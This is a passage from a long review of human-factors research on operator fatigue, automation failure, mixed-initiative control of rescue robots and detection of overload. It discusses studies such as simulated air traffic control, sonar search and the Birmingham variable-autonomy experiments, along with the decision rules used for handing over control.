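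They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and someone taking over needs to know the valve's actual position. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. Eight crews completed each order of conditions, which may have been too few to detect a real difference. The operators' own ratings of how far the software left them "out of the loop" fit the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

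Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion. They also said that the critique had misrepresented them on one point. Part of the disagreement is about method. In a reply to a different critic, they argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. On this view, researchers should study complex workplaces and draw design principles from what they find there, instead of deducing how crews will perform from laboratory experiments on simpler tasks.

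The objection about the valve is convincing, so the plant study does not show what happens to expert crews when their software fails. Jamieson and Skraaning are still right that the 18 experiments cannot show this either. The trade-off is fairly well supported for simple simulated tasks, but its size in a control room with an experienced crew is unknown.

Better displays may reduce the problems that follow an automation failure. According to slides from a NASA lecture, transparency can help because operators who can see what the automation is doing keep better situation awareness. The 2014 meta-analysis found no effect of clearer displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

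### Ratings every three minutes

An experiment on tired or overloaded operators needs to measure their condition shortly before the automation fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) did this with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. The students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them on as they left, and watched for conflicts, meaning pairs that would breach the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The sector held about eight aircraft at a time.

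Half the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. The student had to judge whether the two would conflict or only pass close by. The other half had a higher degree of automation, which resolved conflicts itself. As soon as the student had accepted the second aircraft of a conflicting pair, it sent one of them an instruction to climb 1,000 feet and recorded this in a log.

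Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total. Both kinds of automation dealt with 24 and missed the same six without warning, so the students had to spot those unaided and resolve them. Every three minutes the simulation paused, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. Each failure came about three minutes after a pause, but only a fifth of the pauses came before a failure, so students could not use them to predict the failures.

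Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve conflicts the automation had missed, but the proportion they resolved did not differ reliably between the groups. Students with less automation also intervened more often when aircraft were going to pass close by without a conflict, so their speed may have come partly from a greater readiness to act and partly from a better grasp of the traffic.

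Fatigue ratings were about the same for students with the higher and lower degrees of automation. Workload was lower with more automation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference was in trust, which was much higher among students whose automation resolved conflicts by itself, even though it failed as often as the other group's.

The ratings did help predict which conflicts the students would catch. The analysis separated two comparisons. One was between people, such as a student who was generally more tired than the rest. The other was within a person, such as a student who was more tired than usual for her. With both kinds of automation taken together, each extra point had these effects on the odds of resolving a missed conflict:

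| Rating one point higher | Than the person's own average | Than the average of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times lower | No reliable effect |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times lower | 1.13 times lower |
| Trust in the automation | 1.36 times higher | No reliable effect |
| Engagement | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

A student who normally catches 80% of the conflicts that the automation misses would catch about 70% when her workload is one point above her average, because her odds of catching one are divided by 1.75, falling from 4 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. If her fatigue rose instead, she would catch 74% with one extra point and 67% with two. None of the ratings predicted how quickly students responded when the two groups were taken together.

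Differences within the same student from one moment to another accounted for 63% of the variation in whether students resolved a conflict and 85% of the variation in how quickly they did so. Choosing the most capable operator would leave most of that variation in place.

A team deciding whether to give a tired operator more automation needs to know whether the degree of automation changes the effect of fatigue. The researchers found no evidence that it did. A model that allowed the effect of fatigue to differ between the two groups predicted the results no better than one that did not. When the researchers analysed the groups separately, fatigue was associated with missed conflicts in the group with less automation and had no reliable effect in the group with more. This does not show that automation protected operators, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another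 without the groups really differing.

The study has other limits. The researchers did not deliberately tire the students, so whatever raised a student's fatigue may also have caused the missed conflict in some other way. Workload and fatigue tended to rise together, and the researchers analysed them in separate models, so their effects overlap. An hour and a half of simulated traffic, even after training and practice, is also very different from 22 hours awake.

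Earlier findings from the same research group did not replicate either. In 2022, the group tested 102 students with the same higher degree of automation. Students responded more slowly after their trust rose, by almost ten seconds per point among the most trusting. Among students with low fatigue, each one-point rise in fatigue made responses about five seconds faster. Workload had no effect. In 2025, students with the higher degree of automation showed neither the trust effect nor the fatigue effect, but higher workload was associated with missed conflicts. The 2025 students were more tired and reported more workload, which might explain some of these differences.

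The newer results make more sense, because people who feel overloaded or tired miss more. Trust may rise as people learn what the automation can and can't do, which would explain why higher trust went with better performance. Still, the ratings that mattered differed between two similar experiments, so the exact figures are a weak basis for a system that changes its behaviour when an operator reports being tired.

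### Searching the seabed after a night awake

The sonar study by Smith and colleagues more closely resembles the operator's night in the van. Its participants had all trained for the work and stayed awake for more than 24 hours. They accepted or rejected each target that the software circled on a scan of the seabed, marked any others they saw, and rated how confident they were. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of systems in use, though the exact rates are secret.

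Everyone did four sessions, at 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning. One of the two daytime sessions was without the software. Each scan contained five targets of the main type, and the percentages below are for these.

| | Daytime, no cues | Daytime, cues | 00:30, cues | 07:00 next day, cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
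| Accuracy of confidence | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues (1 to 7) | – | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Participants' sleepiness on the nine-point Karolinska scale rose from about 4 during the day to about 8 the next morning, but they found as many targets as before, and in less time. They remained about as careful with the software, accepting 27% of its wrong cues in the daytime and 23% in the last session. They also still rejected roughly a fifth of its correct cues.

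Confidence and trust did change, and confidence became less accurate. Its accuracy was scored as the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct detection than in a randomly chosen false alarm. A score of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance at separating the two, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The score fell because people became more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections stayed the same. An operator with this problem who is searching rubble for survivors might find as many as before but still send the digging crew to the wrong place.

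People trusted the software less but used it as before. Trust ratings therefore don't reliably predict whether a tired person will ignore a machine or rely on it too much.

The study can't show whether the cues protected people from the effects of fatigue, because participants worked without cues only when they were alert, not at 07:00 the next day. Measuring protection requires four conditions: alert without cues, alert with cues, tired without cues and tired with cues. Suppose that detection fell from 79% to 65% overnight without cues but stayed at 79% with them. The cues would then have prevented a drop of 14 percentage points. If detection stayed at 79% even without cues, they would have made no difference. Smith and colleagues couldn't test tired operators without cues because they had these operators for only one night.

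The limited evidence suggests that the cues added little. They did not help alert people find more targets, and an earlier study by the same group found that detection without cues also held up during a similar period awake. The researchers think that expertise and practice are better explanations. Participants always did the tired sessions last, so their extra practice may have hidden some of the harm from lost sleep. With only five main targets per session, a single miss lowers a person's detection rate by 20 percentage points, which makes a small decline hard to see.

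These findings are consistent with the many laboratory studies in which sleep loss causes lapses. The participants had up to three hours for each scan, and a lapse of a second or two is harmless when the picture stays on the screen and the searcher can scroll back. An air traffic controller or a driver cannot pause the traffic, so good results in an unhurried search offer little reassurance about jobs that require an immediate response.

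### When the car drives itself

Automated driving creates the conditions for passive fatigue. It takes over the steady small tasks of steering and controlling speed but leaves the driver responsible for rare emergencies. In a study by Ficarella and colleagues, participants responded more slowly to changes when a simulated autopilot had required less of them, and they did not respond at all to about one in ten changes.

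How far this happens in cars depends on how much of the driving the car does and what the driver does instead. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving experiments, compares cars that control their speed with cars that also steer. Drivers still have to watch the road when the car controls only its speed, but they can attend to other things when it also steers. With either kind of automation, drivers who turn to another task have worse situation awareness than in manual driving.

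This makes passive fatigue hard to remedy. A driver bored on an empty motorway could stay awake by answering messages, but would then be less aware of the traffic. Extra activity helps only if it keeps the driver's attention on the road. A crossword might keep the operator in the van awake, but driving one of the robots herself for ten minutes would also remind her where it is and how it handles.

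The results for partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep supervising, are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine the studies because their findings conflicted. In some studies, partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while in others the workload was about the same as in manual driving. The studies also disagreed about whether drivers looked away from the road more often. Some disagreement is to be expected, since supervising the car conscientiously may take as much work as driving it, and drivers who supervise less carefully will report a lower workload.

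Drivers may also be poor judges of their own readiness. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which people using automated driving recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, and overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. A slower response under automation could come from passive fatigue or from inattention in a driver who is wide awake, and comparing automated with manual driving doesn't separate the two. The distinction matters because a break may help a tired driver but may not stop a rested one from looking at a phone.

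### Which work to hand over

Whether a piece of automation is worth having depends on how often it fails, as well as on what it does for the operator. Let *b* be its benefit each time it works, *c* the extra cost each time it fails, and *p* the chance of failure. Automation is worth having if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *pc*, which is the same as *p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*)

If a failure does 20 times as much harm as a success does good, the automation must fail in fewer than 1 case in 21, or about 4.8%, to be worth using. An exhausted operator does the work worse by hand, so she benefits more when the automation works. She is also worse at noticing a failure and taking over, so each failure does more harm. If only the benefit doubles, the acceptable failure rate rises to 9.1%. If only the harm doubles, it falls to 2.4%, and if both double, it stays at 4.8%. Fatigue alone is therefore not a reason to automate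 more, because the effect depends on whether the job still needs her to take over quickly and competently when something goes wrong.

The best tasks to automate for a tired operator are those in which the automation can fail without needing an alert operator. If a robot stops and waits when it gets lost, the operator loses some time, whether she is fresh or half asleep. Routine work that someone can check later, such as logging which gaps the robots have searched, is also suitable. This kind of automation also helps an operator who is rested but overloaded, because she can leave the stopped robot until she has dealt with the other problems.

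Marking possible survivors is also a reasonable use of automation, provided the operator keeps searching the rest of the picture, where she may find shapes the software missed. A tired person working against the clock, with hundreds of empty images behind her, can easily fall into the habit of looking only at the marked shapes. The sonar operators resisted this habit fairly well, but they were experienced, had plenty of time and knew that the cues were imperfect.

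Automation is most likely to make things worse when it chooses and carries out actions for hours without trouble, fails without a signal, and leaves a person seconds to respond. The operator has little to do while it works, which encourages passive fatigue, and has no recent practice when it stops. A higher degree of automation made even fairly fresh students 12 seconds slower. That delay would be minor for a robot creeping toward a gap but far too long for a car on a motorway. For a tired operator in that position, a rested relief operator is safer than another layer of automation, because a second person can take over the supervision as well as the driving.

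## Who should start a change of control, and when?

The operator in the van may have no one to relieve her, and she has to pass control to her robots and take it back many times a night. Either she or the software can start each change. If she stops steering robot three, for example, she may want it to drive itself, or she may have paused to look at a shape in the dust. Software that is allowed to take over the driving has to act on a guess about which is true.

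### When a guess is good enough

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a rule for when a program should act on a guess about what its user wants. He was working on LookOut, which read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or fill in an appointment. LookOut estimated from the words of each message how likely the user was to want this help, then compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing.

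The comparison needs a value, or utility, for each of four outcomes. Here are some invented ones for robot three, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | She wants the robot to drive | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes over | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| The robot does nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If *p* is the probability that she wants the robot to drive, taking over is worth 1.0*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.2*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 0.8*p* = 0.5(1 − *p*), which gives a threshold of 0.5/1.3, or 0.38. Above that, the robot should take over. In general the threshold is

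*p** = *c*/(*b* + *c*)

where *b* is what she gains if the robot acts when she wants it to, and *c* is what she loses if it acts when she doesn't. This is the same balance of benefit and harm that decides whether automation is worth having at all.

Suppose she is easing another robot off a ledge, and an unwanted takeover would break her concentration. The value of that outcome falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so *c* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the threshold rises to 0.50. Horvitz makes the same point about a user absorbed in another task, and adds that being rushed lowers the threshold, because failing to help then does more harm. If the value of leaving robot three alone when she wants it to drive falls from 0.2 to 0, the original threshold drops to 0.33. An overloaded operator is often both absorbed and rushed, which in this example gives a threshold of 0.44. A designer therefore can't tell which way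 to move the threshold just from knowing that she is busy.

The robot can also ask her whether she wants it to drive. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if she does and 0.75 if she doesn't. The robot should then do nothing if the probability that she wants it to drive is below 0.20, ask if it is between 0.20 and 0.64, and drive if it is above 0.64. If questions annoy her enough to lower the value of asking to 0.65 and 0.60, asking is never the best choice.

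LookOut withdrew its question if the user didn't answer. That is harmless with a calendar, but silence from an operator on a night shift could mean "no", "not now" or that she is asleep. The utilities are also hard to set for a robot working in rubble. Horvitz let users set the thresholds directly instead of specifying utilities, but someone must still judge how bad each mistake would be. He presented the rule as a design principle with a working example, but did not test whether people worked better with it.

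### Averaging two safe commands

Under shared control the software doesn't have to choose between acting and waiting, because it steers together with the operator. The usual method is a weighted sum, which Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, writes in essence as

*u* = *K*ₕ*u*ₕ + *K*ᵣ*u*ᵣ

where *u*ₕ is the human's command, *u*ᵣ is the machine's, and the weights *K*ₕ and *K*ᵣ can change from moment to moment. If one weight is 1 and the other 0, one party steers alone, so *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending. The method remains one of the most widely used, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

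Averaging the operator's and the software's steering commands can fail badly. Suppose there is a pillar ahead of robot three, and the robot will hit it on any heading within 15 degrees of straight ahead. The operator steers 20 degrees left and the software steers 25 degrees right, either of which would be safe. With equal weights, the robot goes 2.5 degrees right and hits the pillar. Adjusting the weights does little good. If the operator's weight is *w* and the software's is 1 − *w*, the heading is 25 − 45*w* degrees to the right, and the robot hits the pillar for every *w* between 0.22 and 0.89, so it gets past only if one of the two has much more weight than the other.

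*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) proves that weighted blending is suboptimal whenever the operator or the machine has more than one plausible route, because the blend can fall on a bad route between two good ones. Having several plausible routes is more likely when the operator is tired or distracted, since her commands come less often and leave more doubt about where she means to go. The paper lists operator multitasking among the causes.

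An obvious fix is a collision guard, which ignores any human command that looks unsafe. Trautman gives an example where this fails. A robot is crossing a hallway where people are waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The guard detects only the crowd, so it overrides her and leaves the robot stuck at the side as everyone moves.

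Trautman's own proposal, generalised shared control, keeps track of several possible futures for the operator, the robot and the surroundings, and picks the most probable combination. At the pillar, it would choose left or right, never the middle. He proves that this is optimal under his model of how operator, robot and obstacles influence one another, but nobody knows the true probabilities in advance. The paper's cases are thought experiments, so they show how blending can fail but not how often.

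### When only the operator may switch

Traded control can't produce this kind of collision because only one party steers at a time, but someone must decide when to switch. A group led from the University of Birmingham has studied that decision in a series of experiments, starting with the simplest arrangement, in which the operator decides alone.

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, had 24 people drive a simulated robot through a maze and back, and got usable data from 23. Participants saw the robot's camera feed and a map. They could steer with a joystick, or click a point on the map and let the robot drive itself there. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings, which made it worse at driving itself. In another part, they handed the driver ten cards, each with two drawings of three-dimensional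 shapes, and asked whether the shapes were the same. The cards had priority over the driving. Each disturbance came once on the way out and once on the way back.

Everybody drove the course once with the joystick only, once with self-driving only, and once free to switch between them with a button, in varying order.

| | Joystick only | Self-driving only | Operator may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 430 | 484 | 414 |
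| Collisions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time for ten cards (seconds) | 41.7 | 39.5 | 39.3 |
| Wrong answers on the cards | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| NASA-TLX | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

People who could switch between the joystick and self-driving were the fastest and had as few collisions as with self-driving alone. With the joystick only, most collisions happened while people were trying to drive and do the cards at once. The differences on the cards between the three conditions were not statistically significant, but people took only 33.2 seconds on them when they had no robot to look after, so even a robot that is waiting or driving itself takes up some attention.

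Workload was higher with switching than with self-driving alone. Chiou and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the effort of deciding when to switch. Participants called switching "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", and many strongly preferred it. They were trained and alert, and they drove for only about seven minutes. An operator in the fifteenth hour of a shift faces the same decisions and may put them off.

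### A controller that watches progress

An operator absorbed in a set of cards or a radio call may not think to hand over the driving. The group therefore built a controller that could also switch who was driving, described in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019). The controller relies on an "expert", a route-planning program whose map contains no unexpected obstacles. At every moment, the program calculates how fast the robot should be moving toward its goal, and the controller subtracts the robot's actual speed to get the error, *e*.

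A brief stop shouldn't trigger a switch, so the controller uses a running average that gives most weight to the past:

*E*ₜ = 0.06*e*ₜ + 0.94*E*ₜ₋₁

The controller caps the error at 0.1 metres per second. If the robot has been doing well and then stops completely, *E* is 0.027 after five updates and passes the threshold of 0.07 after 20. The researchers chose this threshold, and the 0.06 in the formula, by replaying the drives from 2016 and finding the values that best matched when people had switched.

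In a small pilot, a controller that switched whenever *E* passed 0.07 did so far too often. The researchers replaced the sharp threshold with fuzzy logic, in which an error can count as partly medium and partly large. They also made the controller do nothing when the error is large but the robot is reversing, on the assumption that the driver is trying to get out of a corner. Otherwise, a large error passes control from whichever party is driving to the other. An alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice announce the change.

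Sixteen participants from the 2016 study returned to the same simulated maze seven months later. They drove once when only the controller could switch and once when either the operator or the controller could. The researchers compared these drives with the same people's earlier ones, when only the operator could switch.

| Who may switch | Operator (seven months earlier) | Controller | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
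| Time to finish (seconds) | 419 | 392 | 374 |
| Collisions | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Time for ten cards (seconds) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Wrong answers on the cards | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| NASA-TLX | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed initiative looks clearly better here. People finished sooner, reported less workload and did the card task as fast as they did without a robot. The differences in collisions and wrong answers were not statistically significant. One participant said the robot would do "something meaningful" even if completely neglected. Such confidence may have freed attention for the cards.

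But all the participants had driven this maze and worked on this kind of card seven months before, and the researchers acknowledge that learning may explain some of the gain. When either party could switch, the controller started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and for four participants it started none. So few interventions seem unlikely to have saved 44 seconds. The comparison between the two newer conditions is fairer, because participants did them in varying order. In that comparison, letting the operator switch saved 18 seconds but slightly increased workload.

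### Conflict for control

The next experiment used a real robot and removed the problem of learning by testing all its conditions together. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used the robot to search part of a university building from another room. They had to identify hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for victims, a meerkat for a living one and a teddy bear for a dead one. After searching each area, they had to mark their finds and the robot's path on a paper floor plan. A box that wasn't on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disrupted the laser readings, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

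| | Joystick only | Operator may switch | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 366 | 328 | 350 |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Time on the floor plan (seconds) | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| Errors on the floor plan | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| NASA-TLX | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Operators were again faster and had a lower workload when they could switch control themselves than when they used the joystick. Adding the controller brought no further gain. The average time with the controller fell between those of the other two conditions, and neither difference was statistically significant. With 12 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm.

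Chiou and colleagues blame conflict for control, in which the operator and the machine undo each other's switches. Participants sometimes drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled to get past the box. The controller detected that the robot wasn't getting closer to its goal and switched to self-driving. The operator, who hadn't finished, switched back. The controller paused for a couple of seconds after every switch, which was too short to prevent this. Many participants said they trusted the controller in general but still found it intrusive at times.

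The number of switches fits this explanation. The controller started 3.4 switches per drive, so if operators had reversed every one, there would have been about seven more switches than when only the operator could switch. The actual increase was six. Drives with more switches by the controller also took longer, but the researchers note that this could equally be because struggling operators triggered the controller more often.

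The problem arose because the controller measured progress toward a goal the operator had temporarily set aside. It measured the same error whether the operator had stopped to study a shape or dozed off. A controller that monitored the operator by camera might distinguish the two cases, and Chiou and colleagues suggest giving future controllers some information about the operator's state or intentions.

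Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tried to prevent conflicts by switching control before the robot reached a problem. Their controller divides the planned route into stretches and checks each for known problems, such as laser noise or uneven ground. It uses a table, built from earlier simulations, of how well the robot handles each problem under manual control and when driving itself. As the robot approaches a stretch, the controller selects the mode thathandled that stretch's problems better in the simulations.

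Fourteen of the 15 people tested used both this predictive controller and the older one in a simulated search, while also judging pairs of shapes. The experimenter counted a conflict whenever the operator reversed the controller's change of control within two seconds. Conflicts fell from 6.4 per drive with the older controller to 2.2 with the predictive one, and participants' own reports of conflict fell from 3.9 to 1.7. Nine people preferred the predictive controller, one preferred the older one, and four felt no difference.

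The predictive controller led to fewer conflicts, but it didn't reliably change the time to finish or the workload ratings. People took 10.4 seconds to respond to each pair of shapes instead of 7.9, probably because they had to drive by hand for 45% of the time rather than 36%. For someone who is already overloaded, the slower responses and extra driving could outweigh the benefit of fewer conflicts. The test also favoured prediction, because the researchers had programmed in which problem would occur on each stretch. In a collapsed building, the controller would have to infer that from dusty video.

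### Two hundred searchers

Machine initiative did better in an experiment where it rarely had to take anything from the human. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) gave each participant 200 simulated searchers and ten minutes to find five missing people in a wilderness. Ten items from each missing person's backpack were scattered around that person, among hundreds of irrelevant objects. Everything the searchers found went into a queue, and the participant pressed a button to keep or reject each find.

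Under adaptive control, the searchers chose where to look, and the participant only sorted what they found. When the participant identified a backpack item, some searchers began a close search around it. Under adjustable control, the participant made all changes to how independently the searchers worked, and searchers that finished an assigned area usually waited for orders. Under mixed-initiative control, the participant could send searchers anywhere, but searchers that finished an area chose a new one themselves, and a backpack item triggered a close search without further instructions.

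In a first experiment with 12 participants, the type of control made no significant difference to how many missing people they found. Doubling the irrelevant objects from 200 to 400 increased an item's wait in the queue from 511 to 2,059 time steps under mixed-initiative control, and from 926 to 1,726 under adjustable control. The extra objects did not significantly reduce the number of missing people found, because the other searchers kept going while items waited.

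For the second experiment, with 18 people, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers down and halved their chance of noticing things. Differences then appeared:

| | Adaptive | Adjustable | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Fewest | Joint most | Joint most |
| Estimated probability of success | Lowest | Middle | Highest, about 57% |
| Area covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
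| Time searchers stood idle | None | 18% | None |
| Time steps to sort an item | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The estimated probability of success combines how likely a missing person was to be in the places searched with how likely the searchers were to notice them there. Mixed-initiative control scored highest on this measure but tied with adjustable control on the number of people found. Its clearer advantage over adjustable control was that participants spent less effort managing searchers and sorted finds faster.

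Hardin and Goodrich suggest that this worked because people and searchers were good at different things, the searchers could make progress without waiting for a human, and the screen made it easy to see what many searchers were doing and to redirect them together. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't vary any of these factors. The advantage over adaptive control appeared only after the researchers made the searchers' own methods less effective. They acknowledge that these changes made the simulation less realistic.

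The contrast with the Birmingham robot is still instructive. Participants often overrode the searchers, sometimes wastefully, by sending them from the far side of the map when others were nearer. With 200 of them, a few bad orders did little damage. Nobody had to fight for the only joystick. (How far such numbers can grow before one person loses track is a separate matter.)

### Surprise, authority and responsibility

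One objection to letting machines start a change is that it surprises people. Trautman compares the result to mode confusion in aircraft, where pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing. The Birmingham controller announced every switch in three ways, and the conflicts still happened. An operator can learn from an alarm that control has moved without learning why. Timing and reasons probably matter more. One participant in the 2023 experiment found the predictive controller more reliable because it flagged problems before they were visible. Another preferred the older one because its silly mistakes were easy to catch, whereas the predictive controller might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect".

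Letting the human decide doesn't prevent surprise either. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash, and grabs the wheel. If grabbing the wheel gives the driver full control, a car that was safe is now driven by someone who misunderstands the situation.

People also prefer to keep control and may reject a robot's commands that differ much from their own, according to evidence cited in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*. Some participants in the university building thought the controller was redundant because they could easily press a button themselves. Horvitz would answer that users should be able to stop an automated service easily and that wrong guesses should do little harm. The Birmingham operators could take back control with one press, but the controller could then take it again. If an operator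 reverses a change of control, the controller should not try again until something relevant has changed, or should at least ask first.

A good reason not to make the operator's refusal final in every case is that tired people are poor judges of their own condition. Chiou and colleagues argue that machine initiative is valuable as a backup when the operator is incapacitated or the radio link fails. This is probably the best argument for machine initiative, but their experiments didn't test it. They gave people extra tasks, but nobody was short of sleep.

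Responsibility has received even less attention. Ramesh and colleagues told their participants that neither they nor the machine had final authority over switching. That is a reasonable way to study conflict in a simulator, but at a disaster site it would leave nobody clearly answerable if a robot slid into a gap while control was going back and forth. A log could record who was driving, but it would be unfair to blame an operator who had received control two seconds earlier, with an alarm going off. Responsibility is even harder to assign when control is blended, because if the robot hits a pillar, neither the operator nor the machine chose its heading. A designer can settle some of this in advance by stating who has final authority over each kind of switch, and by counting a handover to a person as complete only when that person has accepted it.

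That condition matters most if the operator is asleep. Suppose she nods off while driving robot three. The robot stops, the error grows, and the Birmingham controller correctly gives control to the robot. A few minutes later the robot gets stuck. The error grows again, so the controller returns control to the sleeping operator, then to the stuck robot, and keeps switching until the alarm wakes her. A robot on firm ground can safely take control from an operator who doesn't respond, because a wrong guess wastes only a little time. It should not hand control back until she answers, and if she doesn't, it should stay where it is and call somebody else.

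## Can a machine detect overload or fatigue and adapt to it?

If the robots' software had a reliable sign that the operator was asleep, it would not hand a stuck robot back to her. To get that sign, it has to measure her as well as the robots. But accurate sensing doesn't guarantee useful help. The software may detect overload correctly and respond in a way that makes it worse. Or its help may work just as well at any time, which would make the sensor unnecessary. Experiments therefore have to show both that a machine can detect overload or fatigue and that the team does better because the machine acts on it.

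### What the signals respond to

One way to measure workload is to give people a second task and see how well they do it with their remaining attention. A falling score suggests that the main task is taking more of that attention, but the score also depends on practice and on which task people put first. It can be updated only when the second task calls for a response. The method needs no trained model, just the person's own score from a quiet period, but the second task adds to their workload. Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system*, had students watch a map for icons that appeared, vanished or moved. The largest group identified about 65% of the changes correctly with only the map to watch, but 44% when they also had to look for armed people in a video.

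Pupils widen with mental effort, but light changes them far more. In *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, Aygun, Fu and colleagues correct for this by calibrating the measurement for each person. The person watches a screen in a virtual-reality headset brighten from black to white in 18 steps, while software fits a curve that predicts pupil size from brightness. Later, the software subtracts the predicted size from the measured size and attributes the difference to effort. A burst of effort shows up quickly, but the researchers needed about 30 seconds of data to tell high workload from a moment of urgency. The method isn't meant for people who haven't been calibrated. It would also be harder to use in a van, where the light comes from four screens and passing headlights.

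Eye movements may help to distinguish boredom from tiredness. When Ficarella and colleagues made people wait a long time for the autopilot to do something, their eyes moved less often and rested longer on each point. Later in the session, people blinked more often and for longer. A classifier used data from the last six seconds before a change to predict whether a person would respond quickly or slowly, but it was right at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It had also trained on that person's data, so its accuracy on new people is unknown. Eye movements also depend on what is happening on the screen. Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, use a cruder measure, estimating the direction of the head with an ordinary webcam. This shows within moments that someone has turned away, but someone facing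 the screen may still be daydreaming or asleep.

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. In earlier studies with the map task, it fell when people took on a second task. But in Chanel and colleagues' firefighting missions, it was higher when people reported more workload, and higher in low-scoring missions than in high-scoring ones. The researchers suggest that high variability can signal disengagement, so a rise could come from an easy task or from giving up on a hard one. Posture, hydration, room temperature and the time of day may also affect the heart. Chanel and colleagues calculated variability over ten seconds, while the watches that Aich and colleagues gave air traffic controllers took about two minutes per reading.

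Aich and colleagues also tested how well such measurements transfer to other people. They trained five standard machine-learning models to distinguish readings taken before a work session from those taken after it. The models were trained on working controllers and tested on trainees in a simulator, then the reverse. Every model failed in at least one direction. A simpler index, built without labelled examples, worked in both directions. Even so, the result shows only that people's bodies differ before and after work, not that the index measures vigilance.

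Teo and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity, the oxygen level at the front of the brain and the speed of blood flow to the brain. They sampled electrical activity 256 times a second, but oxygen only once every five seconds. Movement can disturb both measurements. Different kinds of demand also produce different patterns, so a detector tuned to memory load may miss the strain of doing two tasks at once. Effort may strongly affect one person's brain signals but barely change their heart signals, while another person shows the reverse. The researchers therefore recorded each student for five minutes doing the map task alone and five minutes doing both tasks, and used only the signals that had changed in that student.

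Asking people how they feel takes a few seconds and needs no training data. In the air traffic simulation, students' own ratings helped predict which conflicts they would miss. But each question interrupts the work, an overloaded person may have no time to answer, and people who have slept too little for days barely notice how impaired they are.

Combining signals helps somewhat. Chanel and colleagues used heart, gaze, keystroke and click data to predict whether a ten-second sample came from a high-scoring or a low-scoring mission. The best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 74%, where guessing gives 50%. Without heart or gaze data, the best accuracy was 68%. They don't report holding out whole participants for testing, so the method could do worse on someone new.

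### Why a good detector gives bad alarms

Suppose someone built a much better detector, which is right 90% of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded. It checks her 1,000 times over several nights, and she is overloaded at 50 of those checks. The detector catches 45 of the 50. It also raises an alarm at 95 of the other 950. Of its 140 alarms, only 45 are real, or 32%. If she is overloaded at only 10 of the 1,000 checks, 9 of 108 alarms are real, or 8%. In general,

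share of alarms that are real = *hr* / (*hr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

where *r* is how often overload occurs, *h* is the chance of an alarm when she is overloaded, and *f* is the chance of an alarm when she isn't.

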